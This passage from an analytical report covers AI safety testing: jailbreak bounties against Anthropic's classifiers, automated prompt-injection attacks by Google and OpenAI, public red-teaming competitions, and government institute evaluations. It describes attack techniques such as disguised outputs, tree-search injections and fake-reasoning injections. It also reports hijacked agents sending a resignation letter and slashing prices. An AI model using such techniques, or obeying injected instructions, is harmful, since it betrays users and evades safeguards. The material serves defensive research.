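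Anthropic also argues that the successful answers contained less detail than an unguarded model would give. That was true of seven of the eight questions, but on the eighth the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed a level, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have got. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative later experiment, which applied two jailbreaks to hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Disguising a conversation evidently makes the model worse at science, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce its performance less.

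### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's policy requires protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 for any model that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make these weapons. In May 2025, while preparing those protections, the company opened another invitation-only bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The bounty offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

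The announcement gives no results. The safeguards report mentions "several" jailbreaking methods from the bounty and other tests, and says that Anthropic had effective remedies for the flaws they exposed. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published more precise figures from a test of classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which participants found 13 serious jailbreaks. Four of these drew answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, after an average of 27 hours' work. This was probably the May round, since the model is the same, though Anthropic has not said so. Either way, the clean result of 2024 was not repeated with filters practical enough for regular use.

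In its safeguards report, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for the new filters to be available on at most 10–20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. The company argues that a weapons project would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an attacker would lose access partway through.

How reassuring that is depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic admits it isn't sure, because someone might get a good plan in a short time and carry it out later without help. The argument also holds only if staff notice each jailbreak and close it quickly.

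### How a finding becomes a retrained filter

Anthropic learns of jailbreaks from its bounty and from contractors who watch public forums and black markets. It also runs more powerful classifiers over conversations after they end, when no user is waiting. For each jailbreak, staff consider how widely known it is, how many questions it works on, how much of the model's ability survives it and how badly a fix would affect legitimate users. If retraining looks like the right fix, they are short of data, since a new attack may come with only one or two examples.

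In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) offered a way round this. They tested six known kinds of attack, including gradual escalation over a conversation and requests in cipher, on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind an input filter made by Meta. For each kind, they gave another language model as few as one successful example and asked it to imitate the style with different harmful goals. They retrained the filter on 1,000 imitations of each kind, mixed with harmless requests, then adjusted its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

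With one example of each kind of attack, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. For variants absent from the filter's training data, such as a different cipher, it fell by 93.6%. Variety in the imitations was important. When Peng and colleagues filled a training set of the same size with copies of the original example, 12% of attacks on the retrained filter succeeded, counting both familiar and new variants, compared with about 1.3% when they used the imitations. They also had a model write text patterns for blocking the attacks, which worked well on familiar attacks but considerably worse on variants.

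The experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is withstanding attackers who try to beat the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues had chosen the variants in advance. They also assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and warned that a quick repair comes too late if a single answer could cause serious harm.

Anthropic repeated the test with attacks written by people. According to the safeguards report, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date and trained a filter on imitations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment because the newer attacks were not researcher-designed variants. But the people who wrote them were still trying to beat the old filter, so the test measures how well retraining blocks attacks already in circulation,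 not how long people take to find new ones.

The retrained filter also wrongly flagged more harmless questions. Its false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless biology could probably reverse this.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects such adjustments to take one to ten days in many cases.

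Training a classifier on new examples does not stop some attacks. Testers of the 2025 filters scattered a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or got Claude to disguise its answer so that only someone who knew the question could understand it. An output classifier that doesn't receive the question cannot reliably decode such an answer, however many examples it has trained on. Anthropic had to redesign the system, which should take weeks to months, according to the safeguards report.

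### Cheaper filters in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks Claude's answer together with the request as the answer appears. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they placed a smaller classifier in front, which passes anything suspicious to the larger one. The smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't annoy users. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

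The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Claude produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and the system would normally discard them. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harm. For an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combined both scores.

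Each version went through a round of paid attacks. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Model it guarded | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Cost (2025 filters = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
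| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the practical version of early 2025.

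The claim about false positives is weaker. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample of 5,000 conversations and a filter with different rules. Compared with the 2025-style filters in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the final system's rate is based on a single jailbreak. If that system had been no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants old questions and marking lists to practise on, and replaced four of the eight questions. The extra money and practice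 material should have helped the attackers, which makes the low counts more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Anthropic therefore reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. This was before the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and the new filter that followed. The claim also depends on a strict definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues at one point define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works consistently on a majority of questions. The one high-risk jailbreak in this round answered at least six of the eight, so it would arguably meet that looser definition.

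Anthropic now keeps a bounty open all the time. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on biological threats, so a second winner with a different method can earn as much as the first. Accepted testers get free access to the same model and filters that customers use. The secrecy rules resemble OpenAI's. Participants may say they took part but may not describe any jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

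### The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose that testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success at all would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of that result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 300 failures in a row, for example, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

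The rule doesn't specify which unit to count. For the 113 reports from the 2024 bounty, none of which answered every question, it gives an upper bound of about 2.7% per report. For the 183 active participants, it gives about 1.6% per person. Counting individual queries would give a far smaller and more impressive figure, but hundreds of queries may be small variations on one idea, and they all fail if the idea is bad.

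People who attack a filter also learn from their failures, so early failures can be a very poor guide to later attempts, as the public demonstration showed. At the end of the fifth day nobody had cleared all eight levels. The rule would have allowed for at most three successes, on average, in another five days at the same pace, or 1.2 in the two days that remained. Four participants then succeeded, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the average were 1.2. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But each winner also needed at least 33 hours of work, so nobody could have won on the first day, and that day's failures were almost no evidence about the sixth.

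Attempts also stop being independent once a method spreads. The first success may take weeks, but anyone who copies it can succeed on the first try until the developer closes the gap. The testers may also be unrepresentative. Bounty hunters attacking the version with a small classifier in front of a large one found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

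In other ways, a bounty understates how safe a live filter is. A real attacker has no grader to confirm that an answer is correct, and risks losing the account after repeated blocks. Nobody has measured how much safer these differences make a live filter.

The number of hours of skilled work before the first success is a more useful measure than the probability of success per attempt, because it accounts for what attackers learn as they try. The one high-risk jailbreak of the final system of January 2026 took 30 hours. That would deter most casual users, but one skilled person could do it in a working week.

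## Automated and in-house attacks on live AI agents

People attack a chatbot's filters by typing requests into it, but when a developer gives a model a browser, a mailbox or other tools, people who never open the product can attack it too. Anyone who can email the user, or edit a web page the agent will visit, can plant a prompt injection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user asking a coding assistant to set up a popular software project. A stranger has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a program. An assistant with command-line access could run the program on the user's computer.

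These attacks work because a model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. An agent can pass every test and later read a page that did not exist when it was tested. Some agents also keep a memory or search a store of documents, so a planted instruction can take effect long after it arrives. Developers therefore need attacks they can rerun constantly. Google DeepMind found its first successful injections against its Gemini models by hand, but its testers could not keep up with new versions or with the random variation in the models' answers.

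### Google's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In a typical test, a simulated user mentions a passport number in a conversation with Gemini and later asks it to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email without knowing the number or seeing the conversation. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the function that sends the number to the attacker, which a program can check.

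The attacker is looking for the text x that works on as many users as possible:

x* = arg max over x of E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data and M is Gemini's output. A equals 1 if the output contains the harmful function call with the right data, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over users and their data. Real attackers can't compute that average, so the system approximates it with 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario and reserves some for the final test.

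Google generates the injections in four ways. In the first, one model proposes an injection and another model suggests improvements based on how close Gemini came to following the injection. The second method searches through random strings of text. The third, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), develops several readable injections at once and drops the least promising. The fourth imitates injections that have already worked and can produce thousands of them, so it is useful for creating training data.

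In every scenario, at least one of the first three methods produced an injection that worked on more than 70% of test conversations with Gemini 2.0 when it had no defences. A highly successful injection could cost less than $10 to make.

Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences, some that changed the prompt and others that tried to detect the attack. They ran each attack method once with injections developed against the undefended model and once adaptively, with new injections developed while the defence was on. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of 24 pairings. One of the best defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It held adaptive TAP to 10.8% in a test with a calendar. But it would be awkward in a real product, because users sometimes want an agent to pass on private information.

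Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its successful injections. Staff inserted them into varied conversations and paired each with a reply that ignored the injection and finished the user's task. They generated these replies by adding the warning to the prompt, then discarded any in which the model still obeyed the attacker. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar test shows whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

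| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Model with a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues incorrectly describe as a reduction of about 47%. The average hides how little training reduced TAP's success with the calendar, which is the most worrying result. After training, Gemini 2.5 ignored gibberish even with an unfamiliar tool, but a well-written request still worked on it.

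The success rate on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues admit that testing only with these old attacks would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that protection probably came from the warning, since the rate was 10.8% on the older model with the warning alone. All these figures are for the model without the other guardrails in Google's products, and for the best injection each method found, so they don't show how often a typical attack would succeed on a real user.

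Other defences have also looked strong until someone tested them with stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### OpenAI's attacks on Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) soon reported that several social media users had demonstrated successful prompt injections against it. OpenAI already offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users alert on sensitive sites.

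OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes the company's automated attacker. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it made the agent do things such as send an email or move money. The attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which plays out what the agent would do and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

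In one successful attack, a malicious email sat in the user's inbox until the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI says that the updated agent detects this attack and asks the user what to do.

OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks that had succeeded against it and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to make changes outside the model, such as to monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. When OpenAI sees a real attack, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

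OpenAI did not publish a success rate for injections from before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The public evidence for the update was therefore mostly one example that had been fixed, and Google's results show that stopping old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

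### GPT-Red

OpenAI disclosed more in July 2026, when *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time. It earned a reward for each valid attack, while a varied group of defender models earned rewards for resisting and for finishing the user's task. Without the reward for finishing the task, a model could become safe by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

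OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of that model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But because GPT-Red completed its training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, the test doesn't show how well an attacker trained specifically to beat GPT-5.6 would do. That kind of adaptation was decisive in Google's experiments. The Decoder noted that about 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeeded.

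OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of a public competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios, while the human testers succeeded in 13%. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts could explain much of the gap. If the human figure comes from the original competition, people also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most of the other models, because the organisers added it halfway through.

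A test on a working vending machine is easier to interpret. The company Andon Labs had built an AI agent to run the machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

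OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which also means outsiders can't run it on other companies' agents. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one high-end chip running for 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks, and that it would continue automated red teaming throughout deployment.

### Gray Swan's public competitions

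The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which many outsiders attack the same agents under the same rules. The first large one ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents with simulated tools break their rules in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

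That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the same paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. By that measure, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and those hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones. Every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour tested.

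A follow-up competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), made the task harder. Attackers had to hijack the agent and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. For instance, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and then give a normal-looking summary of the inbox. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. But they had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did.

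The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's poor result came after the training that Shi and colleagues describe, although their tests used the smaller Flash versions. When Gray Swan replayed a selection of successful attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, those attacks were not designed for Gemini 3 Pro, so this comparison has the same weakness as Google's test with old injections.

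Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A developer would therefore learn most from attacks on a rival's more robust model, but Gray Swan gives each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, receive all the attacks. The public gets testing software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's open model Qwen that failed on every closed model.

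Google has a language model turn each of its own successful attacks into many variants, then trains an agent on them. A developer can do the same with successful attacks from competition data. Peng and colleagues used a similar method to retrain filters from single jailbreaks. Developers can also use competition data to test automated attackers, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people.

### The arithmetic of repetition

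With a success rate of p per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, as in the calculations for Anthropic's bounties. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to rates from the tests above. The tests differed, so it is not a ranking of the models.

| Where the rate comes from | p | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
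|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 1,386 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, second competition | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | 139 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "stronger" injections | 3.8% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second competition | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Making each injection a tenth as likely to succeed means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get one through. This helps against a person writing injections by hand, but less against software that can generate thousands.

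Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread their effort evenly. With a 0.5% chance of success each time, about seven scenarios should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, so the formula overstates the danger to a well-defended task and understates it for a weak one. With several models, however, successes came faster as participants learned, because they could reuse a good strategy once they had found it.

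If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, the average number of successes is k × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. An email that hijacks only 0.05% of the agents that read it would therefore hijack about 500 in a million.

Developers can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying jailbreaks, but someone who sends a malicious email doesn't need an account with the AI company. That makes it important to limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI has its agents ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as a purchase, and advises people to stay logged out when a task doesn't require their accounts. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent's decisions. They doubt that users will catch a hijacking by reading the agent's activity log, which is usually too long and complex to inspect.

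### What people still do better

Automated attackers need a goal that a program can score. Google's system checks for an exact function call, so it could miss an agent that reads a doctored review and recommends a worse product. People have to identify that kind of harm before they can automate a search for it.

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, starts from the damage an attack could do and works backwards to the attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a language model could run a scam. The team connected a jailbroken model to speech software, creating a system that could talk to a victim and try to persuade them. A benchmark of forbidden questions would not have revealed this danger, because it came from combining the model with other tools.

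Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, or better. In one operation, testers chained several hand-written injections until a product ran code that took private user data. An automated attack on the model alone would have missed this, because the injections relied on how the model connected to the software around it. Microsoft also uses automation, including its own open-source tool, PyRIT, because it has too many products to test entirely by hand.

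People may also find new kinds of attack earlier than developers realise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* listed fake reasoning among the common strategies in Gray Swan's 2025 competition. OpenAI later credited an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of injection that imitates the model's own reasoning. This injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red may have found a stronger version, but people already had at least the basic idea.

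Many red teamers don't trust the automated tools they have. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automation but avoided the available tools, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those tools were probably much weaker than GPT-Red, so the finding applies more to ordinary companies than to the leading developers.

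### Why findings go unfixed

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This lets testers concentrate on attacking, but repairs then depend on people with their own deadlines. Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said testing began only after the software was built, and some said just before release. A serious flaw found at that stage can mean redesigning a product that managers thought was finished.

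One interviewee had tested weather-forecasting software and found that his team could reach its internal systems and pause the sensors linked to the AI. The defending team could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. On the fifth day of another exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win to avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, which probably made it harder for the testers to press unwelcome findings.

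Rules can also narrow what testers look for. Some interviewees worked from government-backed lists of banned words, and one said his list had four to five thousand terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said her employer didn't want to be the least compliant firm on AI safety but would settle for "the second least", because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

Ren and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It also did not focus on agents or on the companies that build the most advanced models. But prompt injection is partly a design problem, the kind these testers found hardest to get fixed. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Testers of an email assistant could then challenge its permission to send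 messages without the user's approval before other features depend on that permission.

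## Government institutes that test released models

The British and US governments have deeper access to the leading companies' models than almost any other outsider. Britain tests the models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes and later changed their names. AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, so it relies on companies to give it access and act on its findings.

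AISI is much larger than CAISI. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026. The British sum probably covers several years, which would make the gap in annual funding smaller.

### Agreements and access

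NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, dated 29 August 2024, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. According to SC Media, Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results.

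*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements are not legally binding. AISI's arrangements with developers are also voluntary.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they give the testers. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists what the company provides for UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) lists what the company provides to both institutes.

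| What testers receive | From | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Models with some or all protections removed | Both | See what an unguarded answer looks like and score jailbroken answers against it |
| Safeguards still in development | Both | Find flaws before launch |
| Detailed internal rules on forbidden content | Both | Aim at the requests the company most wants to block |
| Scores from the safety classifiers | Anthropic | See how close each attempt came to getting through |
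| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | OpenAI | Learn why a monitor flagged or missed an attempt |
| Details of how the safeguards are designed | Both | Build attacks around the design's weak points |
| Records of known flaws | Anthropic | Avoid repeating other people's work |
| Some safeguards and account bans switched off | OpenAI | Attack one layer at a time without losing the account |

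Bounty participants and criminals have almost none of this. OpenAI says AISI therefore found some failures that malicious users would struggle to find. An institute's success doesn't show that criminals could do the same today. But it still makes sense to test a safeguard against people who know its design, because one that works only while attackers don't know it could fail after a single leak.

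### What the institutes found in 2025

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025. The team found two new software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

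OpenAI reported both the success rate and the repair time. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies for details. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version. The repair time is plausible, though, because engineers can fix an ordinary software flaw without retraining a model. A team that knew only about models, or only about conventional security, would probably have missed the attack.

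AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards lasted longer. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, change the product and correct how it enforced its policies. Some flaws in the product's configuration let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

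OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks of the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried this. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI welcomed the two companies' accounts but gave no figures of its own.

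Both institutes also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after deployment. They got past early versions with prompt injections, ciphers and other ways of disguising harmful text. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published its account.

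Anthropic gives no number of jailbreaks, success rates or repair times for this work. Outsiders can learn much more from the results it published for its paid bounties. (CAISI's later check of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 belongs with the story of that model.)

### How long a jailbreak takes

The best-known measure of a safeguard used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably produces forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

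The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations". But AISI does not name the models or say that one company made both. It also found large differences between recent models from different developers, so the comparison may partly reflect who built each model.

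The report gives only one time for each model. Suppose the two were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same constant chance of success in every hour of work on either. The probability that the second would take at least r times as long as the first is

P(T₂ / T₁ ≥ r) = 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40 this is about 2.4%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A threefold difference would mean very little, because luck alone would produce one at least that large a quarter of the time.

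In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) red team said that the latest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. Jailbreaks for less heavily defended kinds of request took about 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably safer. When AISI compared models using attacks from a Gray Swan competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more than general ability.

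AISI's newest published jailbreaking time appears to be for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, which it tested in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

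Six hours for cyber requests may well be an improvement, even though it is slightly less than the best time for biology in the 2025 report, because AISI said in that report that jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find. AISI's December 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra don't update the figure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI was measuring the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off.

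The nonprofit FAR.AI has measured cost instead of time. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that it combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding any. By the rule used for Anthropic's bounties, up to 0.2% of attacks of this type could still be universal after 1,500 failures. Those failures are weaker evidence about newly invented attacks, which AISI's experts also try.

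Time-to-jailbreak measures how much skilled work the first person to beat a safeguard has to do. It is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak would cause. AISI warns that a model may comply with a dangerous request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

As with the bounties, the time taken to break a model once can be a poor guide to how long the second success will take, because others can copy the method. Breaking the weaker model took only 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the jailbreak.

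AISI's inside knowledge makes its times shorter than an outsider's would be, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Automation makes the hours harder to interpret. The New York Times reporter watched AISI's team use an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax. An expert could start such a program in a few minutes and let it run all night. If AISI also published the number of queries and moderation flags, outsiders could better judge whether a developer would catch an attacker in time.

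### The test that reached the live internet

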